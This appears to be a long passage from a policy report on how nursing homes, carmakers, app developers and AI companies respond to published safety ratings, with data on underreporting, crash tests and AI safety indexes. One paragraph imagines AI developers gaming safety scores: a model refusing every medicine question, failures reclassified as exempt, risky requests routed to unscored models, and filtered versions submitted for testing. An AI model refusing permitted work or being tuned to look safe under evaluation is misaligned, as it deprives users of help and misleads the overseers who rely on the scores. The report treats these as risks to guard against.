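Hospital bills provide an independent check on nursing homes' reports, because a resident who breaks a hip usually goes to hospital whether or not the home reports the injury. Sanghavi and Chen (2023), in *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, matched these bills with the reports of 13,179 homes from 2011 to 2017. Among long-stay residents, homes had reported only 60.0% of the falls that led to a hospital stay with a major injury, and 67.7%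 of the hospital cases of severe pressure ulcers, which are deep wounds from lying or sitting too long in one position.

| | Homes that reported under half of serious falls | Homes that reported at least 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of serious falls reported | 33.0% | 94.3% |
| Hospital stays for serious falls per 100 residents | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Published fall measure (lower is better) | 2.63 | 3.71 |
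| Stars for quality measures | 3.69 | 3.52 |
| Stars for inspections | 2.69 | 2.84 |
| Stars for staffing | 2.98 | 3.21 |

Residents of the two groups of homes went to hospital after falls at almost the same rate. But the homes that failed to report most of their falls looked much safer on the published fall measure and had slightly more stars for quality. They did worse on inspections and staffing, the two parts of the rating that don't depend on their own clinical reports.

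Some of the missing reports may reflect poor record-keeping rather than deceit. States whose homes reported a larger share of their falls tended to report a smaller share of their pressure ulcers, which would be unlikely if some homes were simply honest and others dishonest. Either way, the published measure is misleading, because a family that chooses the home with the fewest recorded falls may be choosing the one with the least complete records.

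Underreporting continued after Sanghavi and Chen's study period. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a 2025 report from the US health department's inspector general, examined falls that sent Medicare-enrolled residents to hospital. LTCCC (2026), a group that campaigns for nursing-home residents, gives their number as 42,864 in the year to June 2023. For-profit homes, chains and larger homes failed to report falls most often. Homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported the falls in the study, and HHS OIG concluded that unreported falls probably explained the low rates. Part of this pattern is expected, because leaving out a fall automatically lowers the published rate.

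HHS OIG's *Home Health Agencies Failed To Report Over Half of Falls* found an even higher rate of missing reports among agencies that care for patients at home than among nursing homes.

Homes can also improve a score by changing which residents count. Some nursing homes give antipsychotic drugs to residents with dementia to control their behaviour, although the drugs can be dangerous for them. CMS began publishing each home's rate of antipsychotic use in 2012 and added it to the star rating in 2015. The measure leaves out residents with schizophrenia, Tourette's syndrome or Huntington's disease, because the drugs may be appropriate for them. A home that records a resident as having schizophrenia can therefore keep giving that resident the drugs without hurting its score.

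*Nursing homes underreport antipsychotic use but overreport diagnoses qualifying for appropriate use* (Chen and Grabowski, 2023) compared homes' reports with insurance claims from 2018 and 2019. Homes reported 87.8% of the antipsychotic use that appeared in the claims, but only 54.8% of the schizophrenia diagnoses they reported had a match in the previous year's claims. Some of the unmatched diagnoses were probably genuine, because claims data are incomplete. Still, both errors make a home look better, which random mistakes wouldn't tend to do.

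These findings cast doubt on an apparent 33% drop in potentially inappropriate antipsychotic use among long-term residents in the five years after CMS began its campaign against the drugs. The campaign also included training and stricter enforcement, and some of the decline was probably real. But earlier research that Chen and Grabowski cite found that the gap between reported and actual antipsychotic use widened after 2012, so homes' own figures overstate the progress.

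### What regulators changed

CMS has gradually come to rely less on nursing homes' own reports. It now takes staffing figures from payroll data, and after 2016 it added five quality measures based on insurance claims. It also gives the quality measures less weight than inspections in the overall rating.

The clearest repair was to the antipsychotic measure. CMS's *Updates to Nursing Home Care Compare* (2025) announced that the agency would supplement homes' reports with insurance records of prescriptions and use claims to check the diagnoses that exempt residents. The change took effect in January 2026. The national share of long-stay residents receiving an antipsychotic was 14.64% under the old method and 16.98% under the new one, so the old measure had missed about one case in seven.

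At first, the new version also mistakenly counted some residents with a history of schizophrenia, according to *CMS Releases Updated Five-Star Quality Rating Program Technical User's Guide* (2026) from AHCA/NCAL, the nursing-home industry's trade association. CMS corrected the error in April 2026 and said the effect on ratings was small. The measure is now harder to manipulate, but it is too early to tell whether homes will prescribe fewer antipsychotics because of it.

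CMS has made less progress on falls. The inspector general recommended that CMS make sure homes' reports are complete, and CMS agreed, but the inspector general still lists the recommendation as unimplemented and expects the next update in January 2027. Homes failed to report 40% of serious falls in Sanghavi and Chen's study and 43% in the inspector general's. The two studies counted somewhat different groups of residents, so reporting may not have become worse, but there is no sign it improved.

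Regulators also have to keep grades from bunching at the top, which happened with San Diego's restaurant grades. In July 2026, CMS raised the scores that homes need for each quality-measure star because scores across the industry had improved since January 2025. Plante Moran's *CMS updates Five-Star QM rating thresholds in July 2026 refresh* (2026) warned nursing homes that they could lose a star without any decline in their care. Raising the thresholds keeps the stars useful for comparing homes, and homes have to keep improving to hold their ratings. But if some of the improvement exists only on paper, an honest home can lose a star because its rivals report fewer of their problems.

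Under a policy CMS (2026) announced in July, the best nursing homes get shorter inspections by smaller teams, and a special icon on the public website. Homes need five stars overall, accurate data and no recent citation for harming residents, among other conditions. About 12% qualify. Inspection budgets have been flat since 2015, and the policy frees inspectors to spend more time at riskier homes, whereas New York's restaurant grades had the opposite effect. But the policy also makes five stars more valuable while reducing one of the independent checks on the homes that have them.

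Inspections have their own weaknesses. Chen and Dillender (2025), in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that nursing homes responded to inspections by hiring more and better-qualified staff and improving care, but also by admitting fewer people and temporarily discharging more residents. With fewer residents, each nurse has fewer people to look after when the inspector is there. Like the surgeons' response to report cards, this changes who is present when the quality of care is measured.

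A study described by the University of Minnesota School of Public Health found that many nursing homes were trying to improve care when they worked to raise their self-reported scores. But the same rating system can lead one home to prevent falls and another to stop recording them, and only hospital bills, not the published score, show which happened.

### What an AI developer could refuse, exclude or reroute

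AI developers could use similar methods to raise a safety score. A model that refuses every question about medicines will never give a dangerous answer about them, but patients will have to look for advice elsewhere, much as the sickest heart patients had to do without surgery. If a score exempts some uses, such as authorised security research, a developer could classify more of its failures as exempt, as nursing homes appear to have done with schizophrenia. It could also send risky requests to a second, unscored model, or submit for testing a version with stricter filters than most customers use. And if the score counts incidents that developers report themselves, the developers that look hardest for failures may get the worst scores. The health-care evidence suggests two defences. A certifier can score what happens to everyone who brings a request, including those whom the model turns away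 or passes to another system. It can also check developers' reports against records that others keep, such as customers' complaints or insurance claims, though few such records exist yet for AI.

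## Car crash ratings and app-store privacy labels

Car crash ratings are probably the best candidate for a successful race to the top on published safety scores. Outside testers crash the cars, and the US government records every fatal crash on public roads, so researchers can compare a car's score with what happens to the people in it. App stores, by contrast, required developers to publish a standard privacy label but let them fill it in themselves.

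### Who tests the cars

Two organisations rate crash safety in the United States. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, started its New Car Assessment Program in 1978 and now awards up to five stars. It drives cars into a wall at 35 mph, stages two kinds of side crash and measures how easily a car tips over. According to GAO's *Vehicle Safety* (2005), a report by Congress's audit office, NHTSA tests models that it expects to sell well, or that have a new structure or better safety equipment. Since September 2007, federal law has required new cars' price stickers to show the ratings.

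The other organisation is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that car insurers fund. It began rating cars in 1995 to fill gaps in the government's tests (IIHS, 2025). Its first crash test used only 40% of the car's width, which puts more strain on the structure than a full-width crash. IIHS rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor in each test, and since 2005 it has given Top Safety Pick awards to those that do well overall.

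The insurers that fund IIHS pay many of the bills when their customers are hurt, so they gain from tests that lead to safer cars. IIHS therefore has less reason to please carmakers than an auditor has to please a client. It does accept video and data from carmakers' own tests for some ratings, because it can't crash every model, and it repeats some of these tests as a check.

### From a few good ratings to nearly all

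Crash ratings rose substantially. NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008) reports that fewer than 30% of the model-year 1979 cars the agency tested would have earned four or five stars for protecting the driver in a frontal crash, compared with 98% for model year 2007. *Collision Repair*, a trade magazine, quotes a similar rise for the first IIHS test, from fewer than 20% of cars earning a good rating in 1995 to virtually all by 2012.

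Carmakers seem to have changed their designs because of the tests. *Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* (2014) found that carmakers substantially redesigned an unusually large number of models in 1995, when they knew the IIHS programme was coming. Among cars designed before 1995, newer designs did no better in the crash test than older ones, but results improved steadily among later designs.

### Did fewer people die?

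A car might do better in a crash test only because engineers have learned to protect a dummy in that particular crash, so IIHS has compared its ratings with deaths and injuries on the road.

| IIHS test | First year | Drivers of good-rated cars compared with drivers of poor-rated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate overlap (40% of the car's front) | 1995 | 46% less likely to die in a head-on crash with a similar vehicle |
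| Side | 2003 | 70% less likely to die in a left-side crash |
| Roof strength | 2009 | 34% less likely to die or be seriously injured in a rollover |
| Driver-side small overlap (25% of the front) | 2012 | 12% less likely to die in any frontal crash |

The last figure is smaller partly because it covers all frontal crashes, only some of which resemble the test. It comes from *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023), which controlled for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. Drivers of cars rated acceptable were 11% less likely to die than drivers of cars rated poor, so moving from acceptable to good made little measurable difference.

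These comparisons may exaggerate how much safer better-rated cars are, because careful drivers may be more likely to choose them. Suppose two cars protect people equally well, and that careful drivers die in 4 of every 1,000 crashes and careless ones in 8, because careless drivers crash at higher speeds. If three quarters of the good-rated car's drivers are careful, but only one quarter of the poor-rated car's are, the death rates are 5 and 7 per 1,000 crashes. The good-rated car looks 29% safer, although both cars offer the same protection.

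In *Are Coarse Ratings Fine?*, Liu, Ranjan and Shiller (2020) found signs that differences in who buys each car distort safety estimates, even in studies that compare the two drivers in the same collision. They correct for this using the detailed crash measurements behind each rating, which few buyers read. A car that just misses a good rating should protect people almost as well as one that just earns it, so if death rates jump at the threshold, the jump probably reflects who buys the cars. Liu and colleagues remove that jump from their estimates of how safe each car is.

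*Do Vehicle Crash Tests Save Lives?* used records of fatal crashes from 1991 to 2011 and controlled for weight, seat belts, drunk driving and make of car. Because carmakers may have timed their redesigns to suit the test, it used the dates when each model would have been redesigned on its usual schedule. Driver death rates showed no trend for cars redesigned before 1995 and declined for those redesigned afterwards, the same pattern as in the crash-test results. The decline implied 10% fewer driver deaths in head-on collisions, a fifth of the total fall over the period.

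The evidence for the government's frontal rating is weaker. Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether its measurements predict injuries in real crashes, and few real crashes are as severe as the test. The evidence therefore supports particular, well-chosen tests more than star ratings in general.

### What an award is worth to a carmaker

Duong and Scott (2025) find in *Do Weight-Neutral Safety Ratings Curb the Vehicle Arms Race?* that a Top Safety Pick award increases demand for a model by about 11%. IIHS changes the award's criteria most years, so the same test results can earn the award in one year but not in another. Duong and Scott used these changes to isolate the award's effect while holding test results constant. Simply comparing winners with losers would be misleading, because safer cars may also be better in other ways.

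Among new cars registered in Texas from 2014 to 2019, an average model had 0.6% of the market, and a safety award would raise its share to almost 0.67%. Part of the gain probably came from advertising, because carmakers and dealers promote their awards. But the source of the extra sales hardly matters to a carmaker deciding whether to strengthen a car's frame.

Other evidence on sales is less convincing. Cicchino (2013), in *Effects of small overlap frontal crash test results on vehicle sales*, surveyed managers at 275 Subaru and 275 Jeep dealerships after IIHS rated small SUVs. According to IIHS's *Subaru, Volvo dealers report sales boost from good crash test ratings*, sales of the Subaru Forester, which had done well, rose 14%, while sales of the poor-rated Jeep Patriot fell 2%. But sales of all Subarus rose 11%, so the rating may explain only a small part of the Forester's gain, unless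 it helped the whole brand. Earlier broadcasts of IIHS crash tests on the television programme *Dateline* had no detectable effect on market shares.

### The passenger's side

By 2012 almost every new car did well in the moderate overlap test, but people were still dying in frontal crashes. IIHS found that about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of good-rated cars involved only a front corner. It introduced the small overlap test, in which a quarter of the car's width, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph. The impact mostly misses the main structure that absorbs energy in other frontal crashes.

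Only about 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating, and 40% were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three quarters of these then earned a good rating. To find out whether the front passenger had benefited too, IIHS engineers crashed the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) reported the passenger-side rating each would have earned.

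| Small SUV | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's, and the door opened. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off. Both cars had visibly different structures on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical but also gave way much more on the passenger's side. IIHS suspected that their makers had used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side.

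Some gaps had causes other than building to the test. Three of the seven cars had similar structures on both sides, and the supports for the steering wheel and pedals naturally strengthen the driver's side. IIHS had also encouraged carmakers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more models quickly, since every car on the road has a driver but many carry no passenger.

The driver-side improvements were real, so carmakers weren't gaming the ratings. The tests also don't show that passengers had become less safe, which the multitask model would predict if the two sides competed for the same engineers. Some carmakers had improved the scored side and left the almost identical unscored side alone, so buyers who took a good rating for one of their cars as a verdict on the whole car would have been wrong about the front passenger seat.

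IIHS said in June 2016 that it might start rating passenger-side protection, and it began in October 2017. From 2018, it also required a good or acceptable passenger-side rating for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+. *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (IIHS, 2017) reported that, of the other three cars in the first group, one was acceptable and two were marginal. Midsize cars may have been better than small SUVs all along, but FenderBender (2018), a trade magazine for repair shops, reported that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in the next round. By 2023, virtually every car IIHS tested was rated good on both sides, according to *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (IIHS, 2023).

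The benefit to passengers is harder to see in death records. A 2026 IIHS analysis found that the death rate for people wearing seat belts was only 3% lower in cars with a good passenger-side rating than in other rated cars. For people not wearing seat belts, it was 16% lower. The analysis attributed 185 saved lives to the passenger-side test. The data are limited because the ratings are recent and cars often carry no passenger. Still, a large improvement in a score can correspond to a small reduction in deaths.

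### Ratings, regulation and liability

*Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* (Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan, 2026) estimates that five IIHS tests together saved 48,352 lives from 1999 to 2024. For each test, the researchers compared death rates in good-rated cars with those in cars with other ratings, then estimated how many more people would have died if the share of good-rated cars on the road had never risen.

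Suppose good-rated cars have a death rate 20% below that of other cars, their share has risen from 10% to 60%, and 1,000 people died in rated cars this year. If the share had stayed at 10%, about 1,114 would have died, so by this method's estimate the test saved about 114 lives.

The assumption that the share would have stayed at 10% is the weak point. Over the same decades, federal standards became stricter, airbags spread and carmakers learned to build stronger frames. Schumacher and colleagues tried to separate out these changes by comparing only cars with airbags and, from certain model years, electronic stability control, which helps prevent skids. This hardly changed the result. They also point out that government frontal ratings began more than a decade before the first IIHS test, so much of the ratings' effect should already have occurred.

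The researchers didn't control for drivers' age or sex or for vehicle weight in the new calculation, and IIHS was assessing its own programme. The total is probably too high, although leaving out deaths in which seat-belt use was unknown lowers it. The researchers cite an NHTSA estimate that half a century of safety improvements saved 40,348 lives in 2019 alone. Seat belts accounted for about half of those lives, and NHTSA attributed most of the 40,348 to federal standards.

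Ratings and rules can also reinforce each other. The roof-strength standard that NHTSA updated in 2009 required only about as much strength as a marginal IIHS rating, so the ratings gave carmakers a reason to exceed it. The standard also applied to any carmakers that didn't care about ratings.

The effect of liability is even harder to separate from that of ratings, because carmakers could be sued over injuries both before and after each test began. The small overlap test allows an unusually good comparison. The two front seats of a RAV4 came from the same company in the same year, under the same federal government and courts. The main difference was that IIHS rated only one side. If regulation and fear of lawsuits had been enough to produce the new structures, carmakers should have protected both sides.

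Carmakers might have protected the driver's side first even without ratings, since every crash involves a driver. To check, IIHS repeated its older moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did about as well as on the driver's side. IIHS thought this was because countries where people drive on the left run a similar test on that side of the car, whereas nobody else ran the small overlap test. Carmakers had protected both sides in the type of crash for which both sides were rated somewhere in the world. This is strong evidence that ratings can change a product, though it doesn't show how many lives were saved.

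### Keeping the test difficult

Crash ratings bunched at the top, as San Diego's restaurant grades did, and IIHS has responded by replacing or retiring its tests. It dropped the roof test in 2022, after virtually all cars had passed and federal standards had caught up. That year it also added a back-seat dummy to the moderate overlap test. The redesigned Nissan Kicks first earned a poor rating in the new version. IIHS (2026) reported in October that the car had improved to good after Nissan changed the rear seat belts. The Audi Q3 and the Chevrolet Trailblazer, which IIHS rated at the same time, were still poor.

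NHTSA has moved more slowly. In 2024 it announced new ratings for features such as blind-spot warning, starting with model year 2026. It postponed them by a year after a carmakers' group complained that the agency hadn't published its pedestrian crash-test procedures, according to Claims Journal (2025). In August 2026 it proposed further delays, including another year for a rating of crash-avoidance technology, according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests*. The National Consumers League, a campaign group, calls NHTSA's star ratings a "participation trophy" because nearly all carmakers earn four or five stars.

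More detailed scores are another way to keep a rating useful. NHTSA doesn't distinguish between five-star cars, though its measurements would allow it to. Liu and colleagues simulated what would happen if buyers saw a continuous score instead of a few broad grades. In the simulation, enough buyers switched to safer cars to cut deaths by 7.4%, or about 1,850 a year. Carmakers might respond by investing less in safety, but Liu and colleagues concluded that the reduction would have to be large to cancel the gain.

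### People outside the car

Both organisations' frontal ratings don't account for the car's weight. A crash into a fixed barrier simulates a collision with a car of equal weight, so a small car and a heavy pickup can both earn top marks, although people in the pickup would fare better if the two collided. Earlier research that Duong and Scott cite found that an extra 1,000 pounds raises the risk of death in the other vehicle by up to 47%.

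A score that counted weight would therefore better reflect the buyer's own risk, but it would encourage purchases that endanger everyone else. Duong and Scott estimate that, under such a score, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier for every 100-pound rise in the average car's weight. The immediate cost in traffic deaths could reach $215 million. When some of the harm falls on people other than the customer, a certifier can do good by leaving out of its score a feature that protects only the customer.

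NHTSA has begun to score harm to pedestrians directly. In September 2026, its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results* listed 102 models from ten manufacturers that had met the agency's new criteria for protecting pedestrians hit by a car. Each car's web page will also show whether it failed or its maker hasn't submitted results. It is too early to know whether buyers will pay to protect strangers. If they do, that would be more relevant to catastrophic AI risks than sales of cars that protect the people inside.

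### Privacy labels that developers fill in themselves

Apple began requiring privacy labels in its App Store in December 2020. Developers declare which kinds of data their app collects, such as location or contacts, whether the app links that data to the user's identity, and whether it uses the data to track the user across other companies' apps and websites. Google added a similar "data safety" section to its Play store in 2022. That section also covers security practices such as encryption.

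Apple and Google require app developers to provide privacy labels, so disclosure doesn't depend on customers avoiding apps that have none. But neither company required independent testing before a label was published. Apple warned users on the labels' detail pages that it hadn't verified the information, and Google made developers responsible for the accuracy of their answers. In July 2022, Google removed the automatically generated list of permissions that each app could request, leaving users with only the developer's own account. It restored the list within weeks, after criticism.

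In *Keeping Privacy Labels Honest*, Koch, Wessels and colleagues (2022) checked Apple's labels by recording what 1,687 apps sent over the internet. They planted recognisable data on the phones, opened each app and didn't touch it again. At least 276 apps, or 16%, sent data that their developers hadn't declared. The true share was probably higher, because many apps collect data only when someone uses them.

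Google's section had similar problems. For *See No Evil* (2023), the Mozilla Foundation compared the entries for 40 popular apps with the apps' privacy policies and found discrepancies in nearly 80%. Some arose because Google's definitions let developers leave out data they pass to companies that process it on their behalf. A privacy policy can be wrong, so this comparison is weaker evidence than recorded traffic.

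Many false labels are probably honest mistakes. In *Understanding Challenges for Developers to Create Accurate Privacy Nutrition Labels*, Li, Reiman and colleagues (2022) watched 12 developers fill in Apple's form and saw them misread its terms. Developers also use other companies' code in their apps, and may not know what data it collects. In *How Usable Are Apple Privacy Labels?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2022) interviewed 24 iPhone users and found that the labels' terms and layout also confused many of them.

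The labels still seem to have affected demand. Bian, Ma and Tang (2021), in *The Supply and Demand for Data Privacy*, compared iPhone apps with their Android versions, which had no labels at the time. After an app's label appeared, its weekly downloads fell by 14% relative to the Android version, and its revenue by 15%. The drop was larger for apps that collected more data and for those with close substitutes. Other changes in Apple's store could have contributed, but the pattern suggests that some users read the labels and chose other apps.

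The evidence that developers collected less data is weaker. *Goodbye Tracking?* (Kollnig, Shuba and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of 1,759 iPhone apps from before and after Apple's new privacy rules and found that the average number of tracking tools built into each app stayed roughly the same. Apple also began to block apps from reading a phone's advertising identifier unless the user agreed. This made one kind of tracking harder, but it was a technical restriction that works whether or not anyone reads a label.

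### Why the two systems perform differently

| | Crash ratings | Privacy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Independent testing | NHTSA and IIHS crash cars, and IIHS audits some of the data that carmakers submit | Developers describe their own apps |
| Known outcomes | Public records count deaths by model | Outsiders can record some of what an app sends, but seldom what happens to the data later |
| Updated tests | IIHS replaces tests that most cars pass, while NHTSA is slower | The stores can reword the form, but it contains no test to make harder |
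| Penalties for false statements | Carmakers have few chances to make one, because others do most of the testing | The stores can block updates or remove an app, but first have to notice the error |

Cloud platforms that test AI models themselves are closer to the crash testers in the first row. But AI has no equivalent of the census of fatal crashes, so a certifier can't easily discover a weakness that its tests miss, such as the unprotected passenger seat in cars.

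Demand for safer products can make self-reporting less reliable. Suppose an app earns $1 million a year with a label that falsely promises privacy, and an honest label would reduce that by 15%, or $150,000. If the store catches one false label in 20 and removes the app for a year, lying costs the developer $50,000 on average and saves $150,000. Honesty is more profitable only if the store catches more than 15% of false labels. If users cared twice as much about privacy, an honest label would cost the developer 30% of revenue, and the store would have to catch more than 30% of false labels.

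## AI companies: what happened after their safety practices were graded

There is no public record of the harm each AI model does, so evidence on how AI companies respond to grades comes mostly from what they publish, promise and release. The Future of Life Institute and a university team have each graded many of the same developers several times, the institute on their safety practices and the team on how much they disclose.

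### How the Institute grades a company

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) groups its 37 indicators into six domains:

- Risk assessment covers a developer's tests for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders take part.
- Current harms covers benchmark results, privacy, serious incidents and military work.
- Safety frameworks are published plans for deciding which risks call for which safeguards.
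- Existential safety covers plans for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance covers company structure and protection for whistleblowers.
- Information sharing covers public disclosures, voluntary commitments and lobbying.

The Institute's staff collect public documents, send each company a 35-question survey and pass the evidence to a panel of experts that the Institute chooses. The 2026 panel included machine-learning professors, governance researchers and the founder of a youth campaign for AI regulation. Each reviewer gives letter grades in the domains closest to their expertise and decides how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, then averages the reviewers' grades in each domain and averages the six domain scores.

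Each domain counts equally, so a better grade for information sharing raises the total as much as an equal improvement in the grade for current harms. One information-sharing indicator is whether the company answered the Institute's own survey. The Institute acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and struggles to tell poor practice from poor disclosure.

### Six companies over four editions

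The Institute has graded six companies in every edition, from the *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) through the *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) to the latest one.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
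| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Average of these six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| Number of indicators | 42 | 34 | 35 | 37 |

The average score rose by about half a point in the first year, then fell slightly. About two thirds of the rise came between the first two editions, when the Institute also replaced its 42 indicators with a set of 34. Some of the rise may therefore reflect the change in indicators rather than better practices.

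The last two editions are easier to compare, because the Institute kept all 35 indicators, added two and changed little about the panel. Small changes in score still mean little. OpenAI's grade fell from a C+ to a C because its score dropped by 0.03, which took it across the boundary at 2.3. The average company score fell from 1.56 to 1.27, but 0.12 of that drop came from adding the French developer Mistral, which finished last with 0.33.

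Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The ranks exaggerate Meta's rise, because only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in December. Raising one domain grade by a single step, such as from a D+ to a C-, adds about that much to a company's overall score.

| Domain, December 2025 to July 2026 | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | B to C+ | D to D+ | D to D- |
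| Current harms | C+ to B- | D+ to D- | F to F |
| Safety frameworks | C+ to B- | D+ to C- | D+ to D |
| Existential safety | D to D+ | F to F | F to F |
| Governance | B- to B | D to D+ | D to F |
| Information sharing | A- to B+ | D- to D+ | C to D |

Both new indicators, on serious incidents and military work, are in the current-harms domain. Based on the letter grades, Meta's average across the other five domains rose from 0.80 to 1.12 and xAI's fell from 1.06 to 0.54, so the new indicators don't explain either change.

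Meta rose in the ranking even though its grade fell in current harms, the domain closest to actual outcomes. It improved mainly in what it documents and discloses. In current harms, reviewers mentioned a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. The lower grade doesn't show that Meta's products became more dangerous, because the new indicators may have brought old problems into the score.

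Reviewers linked Meta's greater attention to AI risks with a change in its leadership, which suggests an internal cause. Meta also answered the 2026 survey, while xAI, which had answered before, didn't. Published grades put little pressure on a company that doesn't mind getting a bad one, as xAI's fall illustrates.

By June 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy, although this is one of the easiest improvements a company can make. If companies cared a great deal about their grades, they would presumably make the easiest improvements first.

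### Three editions of a transparency index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives a developer one point for each of 100 disclosures, such as where it got its training data, what risks it tested for and how much water it used. A high score shows openness rather than safety, though outsiders need some of this information to judge safety. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), graded 13 developers. Six companies have appeared in all three editions, including AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer that sells to businesses.

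| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all graded companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Number of companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who prepared the evidence | Researchers | Companies | Companies (7), researchers (6) |

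The overall average rose 21 points and then fell 17, but much of the fall comes from changes in which companies the researchers graded. Among the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions, the average fell only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, scored between 14 and 32.

In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, and companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This is the clearest evidence from either index that grading changed what companies did, because they released the information in response to the researchers' request.

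According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that submitted reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. The seven companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the six that left that to the researchers averaged 25. Some of that gap reflects real differences in openness. On six indicators that outsiders could easily check, such as whether anyone can download the model, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points and the others 3.5.

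The questions also changed in 2025, when only nine of the 100 indicators stayed exactly the same and 55 were new. The researchers tightened some standards too. Under the old rules, for example, a developer could earn a point by saying only that its language model could generate text. A lower score may therefore reflect a harder test.

Cases where a company stopped disclosing a particular fact are better evidence of decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped reporting how much computing power and energy it used for training. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it restricted in Llama 2 but published no similar list for Llama 4.

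Between the 2024 and December 2025 editions of the two indexes, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all rose on the Institute's index and fell on the transparency index. OpenAI, for example, went from 1.32 to 2.31 on the Institute's index and from 49 to 35 on the transparency index. The indexes measure different things, and a third of the transparency indicators concern data, computing power and other inputs to training, which the Institute's index largely leaves out. A company that wants to advertise its progress can cite whichever trend suits it, which has much the same effect as rating shopping.

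### Why five large developers score alike

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry safety group called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 on the 2025 transparency index. The three leaders scored at least 66, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a low rank but have little reason to seek a high one. If so, competition on the score pushes companies toward the middle instead of the top.

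The earlier editions give this reading some support. The gap between the highest and lowest scores among the five companies narrowed from 42 points in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Amazon rose from 12 points, possibly because the low score was embarrassing, and Meta gave up a lead that apparently brought it little benefit.

But the five companies could also score alike because they face similar reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits discourage all of them from describing their training data, and they may regard their computing resources as a trade secret. OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points for inputs to training, and they got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Two companies that only wanted a respectable total could have reached it by disclosing quite different things, so such similar answers suggest that shared constraints also matter. Wan and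 colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates what its members disclose.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes disclosure mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, an explanation that fits less easily with a shared incentive. IBM raised its score from 64 to 95 in a year when most other companies' scores fell, so secrecy must be avoidable.

IBM may have a commercial reason to be open. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, compared with 30 for the seven that also sell to consumers, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy enough for corporate use. This is the closest either index comes to showing a race to the top for customers. But Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored only 39. IBM probably also gives up less by being open, because it spent about $10 million building the model it described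 and wasn't trying to make it the most capable in the world.

### New safety frameworks and disclosure laws

By June 2026, five of the nine companies in the Institute's index had published safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five had released new or updated versions with more detail as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union. Reviewers welcomed the detail but found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear decision-maker.

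California's SB 53 gives large developers a direct reason to write a safety framework. Since January 2026, they have had to publish one and follow it, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Developers that make a major change must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law lets developers choose their own danger thresholds, which may help explain why reviewers found the frameworks longer but not much stricter. New York's RAISE Act also regulates frontier developers, and Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits.

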